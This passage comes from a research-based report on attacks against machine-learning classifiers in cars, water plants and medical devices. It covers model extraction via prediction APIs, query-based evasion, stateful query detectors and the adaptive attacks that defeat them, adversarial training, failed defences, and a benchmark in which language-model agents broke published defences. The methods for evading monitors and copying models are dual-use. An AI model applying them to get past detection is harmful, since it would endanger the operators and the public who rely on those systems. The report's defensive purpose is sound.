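The theorems cannot give query counts for deep neural networks, so these counts come from experiments. Most of the experiments imitate online prediction services, which receive an input over the internet and return an answer. The amount an attacker learned from each query depended largely on how detailed the answer was.

### Services that return scores

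By 2016, companies including Amazon and BigML were training models on customers' data and charging for queries to them. An answer contained a label and confidence scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to the categories. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested whether a customer could use the scores to copy a model. They trained the target models in their own accounts and queried them as an outsider would. The attacker had no access to the training data but often knew the type of model, because the services documented it.

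Copying an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, 70 seconds and 7 cents. Copying a credit-scoring model at BigML took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes. In every test on the two services, the copy's output matched the original's on all the inputs tried.

So few queries were enough because these models were small. A logistic regression (a linear classifier that also outputs a probability) with d input features has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each exact score gives one equation, so d + 1 scores determine the model. The study's two-class models of this kind needed 41 queries on average. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while the scores Amazon supplied, with 16 significant digits, can carry about 53. A neural network with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs. Image classifiers now commonly have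 millions of unknowns, so copying one exactly would take far more queries.

### Services that return only a label

Withholding the scores slowed the copying but did not prevent it. For two-class linear models, the method from Lowd and Meek's proofs needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For small neural networks, the number of queries rose twentyfold, and the copies were slightly worse.

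An attacker who only wants to evade a model does not need an accurate copy of it. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained surrogates from a small number of starting images and the target's labels, without knowing the target's design or training data. One target was a digit classifier trained automatically by the online service MetaMind. A surrogate that started from 150 images recognised only 81% of digits correctly, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 84% of the images perturbed with its help. To check whether this depended on starting with images similar to the target's training data, the researchers repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The success rate was still 79%.

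| What came back | Target | Queries | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Digit classifier at Amazon | 650 | Copy agreed on 100% of tested inputs | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Scores | Small neural networks, run locally | 5,410 on average | Copies agreed on more than 99.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Label | Small neural networks, run locally | 108,200 on average | Copies agreed on 99.2% | Tramèr and colleagues |
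| Label | Digit classifier at MetaMind, hand-drawn starting set | 6,400 | 78.7% of perturbed images misclassified | Papernot and colleagues |
| Label | Model at Amazon | 800 | 96.2% misclassified | Papernot and colleagues |
| Label | Model at Google | 800 | 88.9% misclassified | Papernot and colleagues |
| Label | Traffic-sign classifier, run locally | 32,000 or 64,000 | 64% to 69% misclassified | Papernot and colleagues |

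In the last four rows, an attempt is one perturbed image submitted once. The query counts for traffic signs are calculated from the paper's formula and the size of its starting sets. The MetaMind model already misclassified about 5% of unaltered digits, and the perturbations against it were large, since each pixel could change by up to 30% of the range from black to white. A person could still read the digits, but most later studies set a much tighter limit.

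The traffic-sign test is the closest to a physical system. Perturbations from a surrogate that recognised only 60% of the signs transferred at least as well as those from surrogates that recognised 71%. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of its usefulness to an attacker. Papernot and colleagues also tried and failed to train surrogates by querying the target with random noise. The attacker needs at least a few realistic inputs, which again makes road signs an easier target than a plant with private data.

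### When the answer is an alarm

Other attacks do without a surrogate and search for a perturbation by querying the target directly. The first one to use labels alone needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and later ones reduced this by one to three orders of magnitude. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is the wrong thing to count. If the classifier's job is to catch bad inputs, each query that it catches may cost the attacker an account or bring an investigation, while a query that passes costs almost nothing. They write the cost of an attack as

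cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier catches, c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a caught one.

One study measured existing attacks on ImageNet photographs, counting a query as caught when the classifier gave the correct label. The median attack took between 328 and 9,731 queries per image, depending on the method, and the classifier caught 50% to 84% of them. The method that needed the fewest queries still had 244 of its 328 caught. If evading a plant's anomaly detector took as many queries, with as many caught, the control room would receive 244 alarms before the attacker found data that passed.

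Attackers can trigger fewer alarms by making more harmless queries. Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of caught queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Some methods needed only a moderate number of extra queries to do this, but for one of the most efficient, caught queries fell by a factor of less than two while harmless ones increased at least 350-fold. They conclude that such a trade makes sense only if a caught query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one. That may well be the case in a plant, where one alarm may lead the operators to find the intruder. But this method started with about 800 harmless queries per image, so a 350-fold increase means about 280,000 per image, which would take more than three days at one query a second.

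### Why query counts are hard to compare

A query count means little without the study's definition of success, as results for the Boundary Attack show. The method originally needed more than 100,000 queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured an average of 14,720 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found a median of 2,076 on the same data set and 69,509 on ImageNet, where Debenedetti and colleagues found a median of 4,555. These studies used essentially the same method, but they set different limits on the perturbation and measured its size differently. Debenedetti and colleagues also accepted any wrong label, whereas the other two studies required a particular one.

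Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks, cited in Zhang's *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), found that researchers often made more serious mistakes, such as choosing convenient assumptions about the attacker, testing without adaptive attacks and omitting strong adversaries. Convenient assumptions make an attack look more practical than it is, while testing against weak adversaries makes a defence look stronger than it is. Zhang also counted 34 attack papers for every defence paper among the works the review cites, and takes such imbalances as a sign that the field rewards work on attacks more than work on defences. However, a review of attacks will naturally cite more attack papers, and the ratio across all 16 reviews that Zhang counted was only 1.24 to 1.

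### What a car, a plant or a medical device gives back

None of the three normally gives an outsider scores. They differ in who can send inputs and what happens when the classifier catches one.

| Machine | Who can send it inputs | What comes back | Cost of a caught query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with driver assistance | Anyone who owns or rents one | At best a label, such as a sign shown on the dashboard, or a reaction such as braking | Close to nothing on private land |
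| Water plant or substation | Someone already inside the network | Nothing, unless the intruder can see the operators' screens or infer an alarm from what they do | Possible discovery |
| Heart monitor or similar device | Anyone who buys one | A category or an alarm | Close to nothing on a workbench |

Debenedetti and colleagues name a self-driving system as a possible target for label-only attacks by someone who has the machine but cannot get past its hardware protection. This attacker can query freely but slowly. If showing a sign to a car and noting the result takes a minute, 800 queries take more than 13 hours and 64,000 take 44 days of nonstop work. An intruder in a plant can send data faster but can risk very few alarms, so the argument about the harm caught queries do to an attacker applies most strongly there.

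### Models stored on devices

An attacker who can extract the model from a device no longer needs to query it. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe extraction as a systemic threat to prediction services. They argue that driving is among the affected fields because attackers with black-box access can reconstruct object-detection and path-planning models. This requires many queries with usable answers, which a car's dashboard does not readily provide.

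For models that run on local devices, Zhao and colleagues point to side channels, meaning physical traces of a computation such as electromagnetic emissions or the timing of memory access. Reducing what the screen displays does not help against these attacks, because the attacker learns from signals the manufacturer never intended as output. According to Zhang, a review by Horváth and colleagues found that researchers could carry out such attacks in laboratories with fairly accessible measuring equipment and off-the-shelf hardware. Effective defences may require redesigned chips or deliberate noise in the hardware, which only the manufacturer can add.

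Little is known about how well commercial products resist model extraction. Zhang quotes another review, by Nayan and colleagues, who were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of extraction. Companies may still have defences, since, as Zhang points out, they have good reasons to keep them secret. The laboratory results show that a device can leak information about its model without receiving a single suspicious query. Once an attacker has recovered the whole model, every attack on it is white-box, and defences that limit or monitor queries no longer apply.

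### Private details, coarser answers and query limits

The simplest defence is to publish less about the model. Papernot and colleagues tested nine surrogate designs against a digit classifier. Perturbed images made with the surrogate that shared the target's design fooled it 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for the other eight. Hiding the design would therefore have made this attack less successful but not stopped it, and the researchers considered the effect of the design limited. Secrecy about design can also be temporary. Tramèr and colleagues worked out several undocumented features of Amazon's service by testing guesses against its answers.

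A service can also round the scores it returns. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by repeating their attack on linear models with several categories. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that received only labels. For most decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of simple questions, rounding to three or four places severely disrupted the copying. Withholding scores entirely gives more protection but makes the service less useful to honest customers who need to know how certain an answer is. Limiting scores adds little protection for a car, because its driver already sees none and has a legitimate use for the label.

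To counter model theft, *Deep Learning Model Security* (2024) recommends limiting the number of queries per user or internet address and adding slight randomness to the answers. It also suggests watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that help the owner recognise a stolen copy later but do not stop the theft. A limit of 100 queries a day per account would stretch an 800-query attack to eight days, but an attacker with eight accounts would still finish in one day. How much a limit helps therefore depends on how hard it is to get more accounts, and researchers disagree about that. Chen and colleagues assume that accounts are hard to get because each requires something like a valid credit card or phone number, while Li and colleagues assume that a determined attacker has as many accounts as needed.

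### Detectors that remember earlier queries

An attacker searching for a small perturbation has to submit many nearly identical inputs. Chen and colleagues proposed detecting this search instead of judging each input separately. Their detector records each account's queries. A neural network converts every image into a short list of numbers, so that images that look alike get similar lists. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier ones and calculates their average distance from it. If that distance is below a threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack and can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order.

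Two existing attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier both eventually succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 6,377 detections and the other 288. If the attacker lost one account per detection, perturbing a single image would use up hundreds or thousands of accounts. Dividing queries by detections gives about 51 queries per detection for both attacks. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its record after each detection, so it was detecting the attacks about as often as it could.

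Clearing the record also lets most of the attacker's queries through. Li and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, so an attacker who carried on with new accounts succeeded in 78% to 100% of attempts. Their system, Blacklight, keeps one record for all accounts and rejects each suspicious query. It reduces every image to a fingerprint of 50 short codes, calculated from randomly scrambled pieces of the image, and flags a query if more than half of its codes match those of an earlier one. Comparing codes is fast enough for a service with millions of queries.

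The Blacklight defence detected every attack in Li and colleagues' main tests, which covered five attack methods and four image tasks, including traffic-sign recognition. Detection took two to seven queries for four of the methods and 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. No attacker who kept querying after detection succeeded within 100,000 queries, and the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. Without the defence, the median attack on the traffic-sign model took about 3,000 to 25,000 queries for three of the methods, while the other two failed more often than not within 100,000.

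Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that adaptive attacks could raise the success rate against four such detectors, including Blacklight, to almost 100%. Before the attacks were adapted, the success rate against the best of these detectors was close to 0%.

Chen and colleagues state that their detector cannot catch an attack prepared offline on a surrogate model, because the service receives only the finished input. Better engineering cannot remove this limitation, which the other detectors share. Collecting labels to train the surrogate may leave a trail, and researchers have proposed detectors for that as well, but training it on public data leaves no trail.

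### False alarms from ordinary cameras

Requiring a closer match before the detector flags a query reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) proves upper limits on how much such a detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar to one another, which makes comparisons between individual queries unstable.

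Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, measured how serious this is by mixing attack queries with 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 stills from two camera feeds. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged 31% of the harmless images in the CIFAR-10 test and 42% in the ImageNet test, mostly camera stills. The stills made up about 29% of the harmless images, so 31% is roughly what one would expect if Blacklight flagged nearly every still. The earlier false-alarm rate of under 0.1% came from collections of separate photographs, where two images are seldom alike.

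Lee and colleagues then adjusted Blacklight's settings to suit the mixture and also tried their own detector. It first looks for similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them show a pattern over time. They reasoned that an attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, whereas the scores for stills from a fixed camera should vary at random.

| Detector | Attack queries flagged (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Harmless images flagged (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
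|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, adjusted settings | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' detector | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

In its inventors' tests, the new detector also withstands the kind of adaptive attack that defeated Blacklight, but the history of such defences is a reason to wait for independent tests. The assumption about random scores is also doubtful for machines that move. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the image and the sign detector's confidence tends to rise steadily, even without an attacker. Readings from a filling tank drift similarly. Both would give the new detector similar inputs and a pattern over time, the combination it treats as an attack.

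Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is high for a machine that runs all day. A machine that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so it would raise about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. Over a year, it would raise about 31,500. If an intruder's probing set off 100 genuine alarms in the same year, only about one alarm in 300 would be real, and operators would have good reason to stop checking them. At 6%, the new detector's rate on ImageNet, there would be more than 5,000 false alarms a day.

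The same arithmetic applies to anomaly detectors in industrial plants. A detector that makes one decision a second can raise only one false alarm in 2.6 million decisions on harmless data if false alarms are to stay down to one a month. Few laboratory data sets are large enough to confirm such a rate. A detector that made no mistakes on 50,000 harmless inputs could still, at the usual 95% confidence, have a true false-alarm rate of 0.006%, or five false alarms a day. In practice, false alarms tend to come in bursts, because whatever caused one is often still there a second later. Operators may treat a burst as a single incident, so their workload may be lighter than the daily total suggests. But because of these bursts, waiting for several alarms in a row filters out fewer false ones than it would if they were independent.

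### What online services cannot show about closed products

In the experiments with online services, the attacker set every input value exactly. An attacker probing a car has to hold an object in front of a camera, and the view changes between attempts. If two attempts give different results, the cause may be the change in the object or a cloud changing the light. The attacker has to repeat the measurement to find out, so 800 queries to an online service are not equivalent to 800 presentations of a sign.

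More than one component also produces the result. A dashboard may show a speed limit only after the car has recognised it in several frames or compared it with a map. A surrogate trained on what the dashboard displays would therefore imitate the classifier and these later steps together. The service experiments did not test whether perturbations made with such a surrogate would fool the classifier itself.

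The attacked models also differed from those in products. Tramèr et al. and Papernot et al. attacked models they had set up themselves, mostly on small public data sets. The traffic-sign classifiers received small pictures that each contained one sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in a street. A manufacturer may also replace the model with a software update during the probing, which would make some of the collected answers obsolete.

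None of this makes a closed product safe. A buyer can test it in private for months, without an account that anyone could block, and may be able to recover the model through a side channel. An attacker can also skip the probing by training a surrogate model on public road images and relying on attacks that fool the surrogate to transfer to the product. Only tests on cars on sale can show how often that works.

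## Digital experiments on making classifiers harder to fool

Limiting or monitoring queries cannot stop a perturbation that an attacker prepared on a surrogate model, so the classifier has to withstand it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defences of this kind into three groups: training the classifier on perturbed inputs, cleaning each input before classification, and using a second model to detect and reject altered inputs. Unlike certified robustness, which is proved, the robustness of these defences is measured by attacking them, so weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is.

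### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, a score that rises when the network gives the correct label too little probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the harder goal on which most adversarial training now rests. They look for the parameters that solve

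min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is again the set of permitted perturbations, and E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximum loss.

For each batch of training images, the computer searches for a damaging perturbation of each image. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the loss on the perturbed images, paired with their correct labels. Because this changes the network, the search has to start afresh for the next batch.

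For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the worst permitted perturbation shifts the score by 1.0. An input whose score is on the correct side of the threshold by a margin of 0.8 therefore counts as correct in ordinary training but as an error in adversarial training. To fix the error, training has to widen that margin or shrink the weights.

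Deep networks have no such exact solution. The search follows the slope of the loss, called the gradient, in small steps and may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The losses were all similar, which suggests, but does not prove, that the search seldom falls far short of the worst perturbation.

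On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale (8/255, or about 3% of the range), their network labelled 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. The same design reached 95.2% on ordinary images with ordinary training. Training against a weak, one-step search failed at this limit because the network learned to resist only the perturbations that search produced. Small networks also failed, assigning every image to the same class. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a robust boundary between classes is more complicated than an ordinary one and takes a larger network to represent.

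An attacker without access to the model was much less successful. Perturbations made on a separately trained robust copy left the network with 64.2% accuracy, and those made on a normally trained copy left it with about 86%, close to its accuracy without an attack.

### The best results on a standard benchmark

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for defended image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 adversarially trained models on four of RobustBench's lists. The table gives the leaders as of July 2026, with the 2017 result for comparison.

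| Model | Images | Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Average of 98 listed models | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| Leader, from 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Leader, from 2024 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 size 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| Leader, from 2024 | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% |
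| Leader, from 2024 | ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% |

Accuracy under attack is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacks. Among images the network originally classified correctly, the attack success rate against the first CIFAR-10 leader is about 20%. The 2017 figure comes from its authors' own attack, so the comparison with it is approximate. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and better results may exist that nobody has submitted.

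All four leaders use the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It removes small variations in an adversarially trained network's internal signals by replacing any value close to a signal's average with the average itself. This raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. But Amini and colleagues acknowledge that it also hides the gradient that many attacks follow, and that attacks designed for their method reduce its accuracy slightly. The modified network remained well ahead of the original in their tests, but the top figure overstates what it would achieve against an attacker who knows the defence.

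Further progress would probably take far more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network behind the 73.71% result on 300 million artificial images, although CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Searching for perturbations made each training step take about nine times the usual computation. From a series of smaller runs, they estimated that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level with the methods of the time would take roughly a billion times the computation they had used.

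Part of the ceiling comes from the test itself. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on attacked images, because about a tenth of the perturbations had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fit. To score perfectly, a classifier would have to give labels that people would reject. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore want attacks that produce only valid images. Their estimates assume that training methods stay the same, so a better algorithm could make the projected resource requirements obsolete.

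### Cleaning inputs

An input cleaner processes each image before the classifier receives it. It may smooth the image or rebuild it with a generator to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. Input cleaners are attractive for older products because a manufacturer can add one without retraining the classifier.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested two cleaners against an attacker who knew about them. Classifier accuracy under attack was 0% on ImageNet with a set of image transformations by Guo and colleagues, and 9% on CIFAR-10 with the other cleaner. A cleaner adds a computation step between the image and the label, and an attacker who knows that step can account for it. Newer cleaners use much better image generators, so the 2018 figures do not apply to them, but they also need to be tested against an attacker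 who knows about them.

### Combining several models

An ensemble runs several models and combines their answers. It helps only if the models make different mistakes. If an attack fools each of three models on 20% of images, the majority is wrong on about 10% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when the same perturbations fool all three. The second case is more realistic because perturbations often transfer between models, and an attacker who knows the whole ensemble can target all its members at once. Some designers therefore train the members to disagree on perturbed inputs.

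Combining models has improved ordinary accuracy more. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system that mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one, came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to Bunzel. This was the smallest gap among the 98 models tested at the 8/255 limit.

### Rejecting altered inputs

Unlike the query monitors described earlier, a detector of altered inputs checks each input separately for statistical traces of a perturbation and rejects the input if it finds them. Athalye and colleagues tested one such detector from 2018 and measured 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

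Detectors also reject some harmless inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a system may be allowed to refuse adversarial images but still have to classify images that are merely noisy. Cameras produce many such images in rain or at dusk. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report how accuracy on ordinary inputs falls as the detector gets stricter, because a single detection rate can hide many false rejections.

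### Why published defences kept failing

Those results for cleaners and detectors came from a review of nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless or misleading, so the standard attacks failed even though damaging perturbations still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence overcame six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits set in the defence's own paper. Adversarial training did not rely on this effect, and its accuracy in the same review was 47%, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported.

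Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Its own attacks reduced the accuracy of thirteen recent defences, two of them ensembles, below what their papers had claimed. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. Twelve of the teams behind these defences accepted the results, and the other did not reply.

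Almost all of these defences had already been through some form of adaptive test, but often their designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. A designer also has less reason than an opponent to keep looking for an attack that works once attacks start to fail. Neither review used a random sample, so thirteen failures out of thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before they knew the results, and took them from peer-reviewed conferences.

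AutoAttack was meant to make testing depend less on the designer's effort. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's inventors ran it on more than 50 published models and found that many papers had overstated accuracy under attack by more than ten points. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so it cannot adapt to a new defence, as the MeanSparse record illustrates. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks could not be automated at all.

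Language models have since made that claim doubtful. In Carlini and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, language models working as agents tried to break 51 implementations of published defences. The best agent broke 21% of them. Another broke only 13%, but it broke 75% of the versions that the designers of a course had rewritten to be easy to study. These figures date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. If agents become good at this work, designers could use them to test a defence much more thoroughly before publishing it, and attackers could do the same to a product.

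### What a sound test requires

A claim of robustness has to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Without one, according to the guide by Carlini and colleagues, nobody can show the claim to be false. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the system's outputs. The parameters of a model in a mass-produced car are a poor secret by this standard, because a buyer may recover them through a side channel and replacing them means retraining the model and updating every car.

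The attack has to target the whole defence, including any cleaner or detector, and be adapted to it. The guide calls for several kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients and some transferred from a surrogate model. It also lists checks on the attacks themselves. For example, an attack should succeed more often when larger changes are permitted, and should always succeed when there is no limit. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

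Researchers should also report accuracy on ordinary inputs, and release the code and the trained model so that others can check the defence. For the 2025 benchmark, researchers selected 211 defence papers with public code but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Most of these defences are therefore hard for anyone else to check, though the researchers stress that this does not make the other papers wrong.

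Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise the habit of treating five known warning signs of obfuscated gradients as a complete test. Defences that add random noise inside the network can show none of the signs even when their apparent robustness comes from obfuscation. According to the 2019 guide itself, a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on its list. Failed attacks can only make a claim of robustness more believable, by an amount that depends on who tried and how hard, because a single successful attack would still refute it.

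### What carries over to a safety-critical machine

Worst-case testing is useful for safety even when nobody expects an attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a search for the worst case might find it directly.

A good score applies only to changes in the permitted set S. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on small changes to every pixel gives limited protection when the change is measured in another way. According to the guide, resisting small changes does not imply resisting realistic ones, but a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. The benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling models out than for approving them. Designers can choose a set S that describes stickers or rewritten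 sensor readings, but they have to do so before training, and attackers don't have to stay within it.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is easier to measure. Bunzel found that the 30 robust models on ImageNet were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The top-ranked robust model on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit misclassifies about one ordinary image in 16, compared with one in 200 for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that difference comes from better designs and additional training data rather than robustness training.

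Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on clean inputs depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the ordinary model of those two CIFAR-10 models fails on every attacked image. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. If an error under attack is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 13,000. Most cars will never encounter an adversarial road sign, and an ordinary misreading can also cause a crash, so a manufacturer could reasonably reject a robust model that misreads many more clean signs. The case for robustness is stronger where an attacker can time an attack to do the most damage.

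Onboard computers limit how large a network a machine can run, which the leaderboards don't take into account. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation in the data centre but adds no step when the machine is running. However, the networks can be large. Bartoldson and colleagues studied models with 6 million to 316 million parameters for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. A video frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2,000 times as many pixels, and the computation in networks of this type grows roughly in proportion. They also found that earlier researchers had made their networks larger than necessary. With the same training budget, a network a third of the size scored one point higher under attack, so a manufacturer can sometimes use more computation in training to reduce the computation needed in the car. An ensemble of five such networks would need five times the computation for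 every frame.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey of 237 papers by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, covers threats to a system's perception, planning and control, from data collection through training to operation. It scores 30 defences, half from general image research and half from work on autonomous systems, on whether they work in real time, adapt to new threats, can explain their decisions and use few resources. None of these four scores measures accuracy under an adaptive attack, so a high total would show that a defence is practical for a vehicle, but not that it stops attacks.

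The survey also argues that single-image benchmarks don't measure how a perception error affects planning and control, where it can grow. The error can also have no effect, as with the earlier controller that brakes on a single correct detection, or when another sensor contradicts the camera. A model's score of 75% on separate images therefore doesn't show whether a car using it is safe.

### Whether the field rewards attacks too much

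Zhang blames the scarcity of usable defences partly on incentives. An attack paper succeeds by breaking one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to hold across models, data sets and future attackers without making the product slow or inaccurate. Defences can also interfere with one another, since one that improves robustness may weaken privacy. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews. Those from security conferences and journals included 189 on attacks and 90 on defences, while those from AI venues were nearly balanced, with 332 on attacks and 297 on defences. Several of the largest AI conferences had more defence papers than attack papers, but the main computer-vision conferences had far more attack papers.

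The counts depend heavily on the choice of review. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues included 115 defence papers and 68 attack papers, the opposite imbalance to the first count, and only 33 of the defence papers dealt specifically with autonomous systems. Both counts reflect what reviewers chose to cite or include, as Zhang acknowledges for the first, not how much research the field produces.

Sorting papers into attacks and defences is also a problem. The reviews by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues would probably count as attack papers under Zhang's rules, yet they did more than most defence papers to show designers what works. Carlini and colleagues write in the 2025 benchmark paper that academics usually give no credit for breaking a single defence, so researchers publish only when they can break many at once. If so, the field rewards new attacks and defences but gives too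 little credit for the dull work of checking one defence properly.

Zhang considers the objection that researchers must understand threats before they can counter them, and finds it weak for adversarial perturbations, which they have studied for more than a decade. Zhang partly accepts a second objection, that the shortage is not of defence papers but of the engineering that turns them into working protection. The 46 working defences out of 211 support this objection, as does the small number of defence papers written for autonomous systems. Paying for more defence papers of the usual kind would do little about either problem. Funding independent tests, maintained code and trials on the hardware that vehicles and plants use would do more, although Zhang proposes no particular measures and nobody has measured which incentives work.

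## Testbed studies of water plants and industrial control

Some trials on plant hardware already exist. The Singapore University of Technology and Design runs two small water plants, called testbeds, where researchers can attack pumps and valves without endangering anyone's water supply. Researchers often use recordings from these plants to train industrial anomaly detectors and to try to evade them.

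### The plants and their recordings

The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed fits in a room and purifies water in six stages, including chemical dosing and reverse osmosis. Its public recording covers 11 days, with 51 sensor and actuator values every second. The plant ran normally for seven days. Over the other four, researchers carried out 36 attacks with aims such as making a tank overflow or a pipe burst. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) point out in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* that the researchers usually didn't try to hide the effects of the attacks.

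The other plant, Water Distribution (WADI), sends water from reservoirs to six consumer tanks. Its recording covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 or 16 attacks, depending on the source. WADI's creators told Kravchik and Shabtai that demand for water changed every hour and that some sensors were faulty or very noisy. Detectors do worse on WADI than on SWaT, and Kravchik and Shabtai think WADI is probably closer to real life. Researchers also use BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated water network that records 43 variables and includes a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

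### From normal readings to an alarm

A reconstruction-based detector learns only what normal operation looks like. Its designers train a neural network on attack-free readings until it can reconstruct them closely. A common design is the autoencoder, which compresses the readings into fewer numbers before reconstructing them. The compression keeps the network from simply copying its input, so it has to learn how the readings depend on one another. For example, opening a valve should raise both the flow through it and the level in the tank it feeds. Closely related detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones.

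Once the plant is running, the detector compares each new reading with its rebuilt value. Write dᵢ for the difference on sensor i. With n sensors, the error at that moment is

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n.

The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error ε exceeds a threshold θ. Most attacks break some of the relations that the network has learned, so it reconstructs the readings poorly and ε rises. In one widely studied autoencoder detector, θ is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. The detector can also average ε over a window, such as the last 60 seconds, to avoid alarms over brief spikes.

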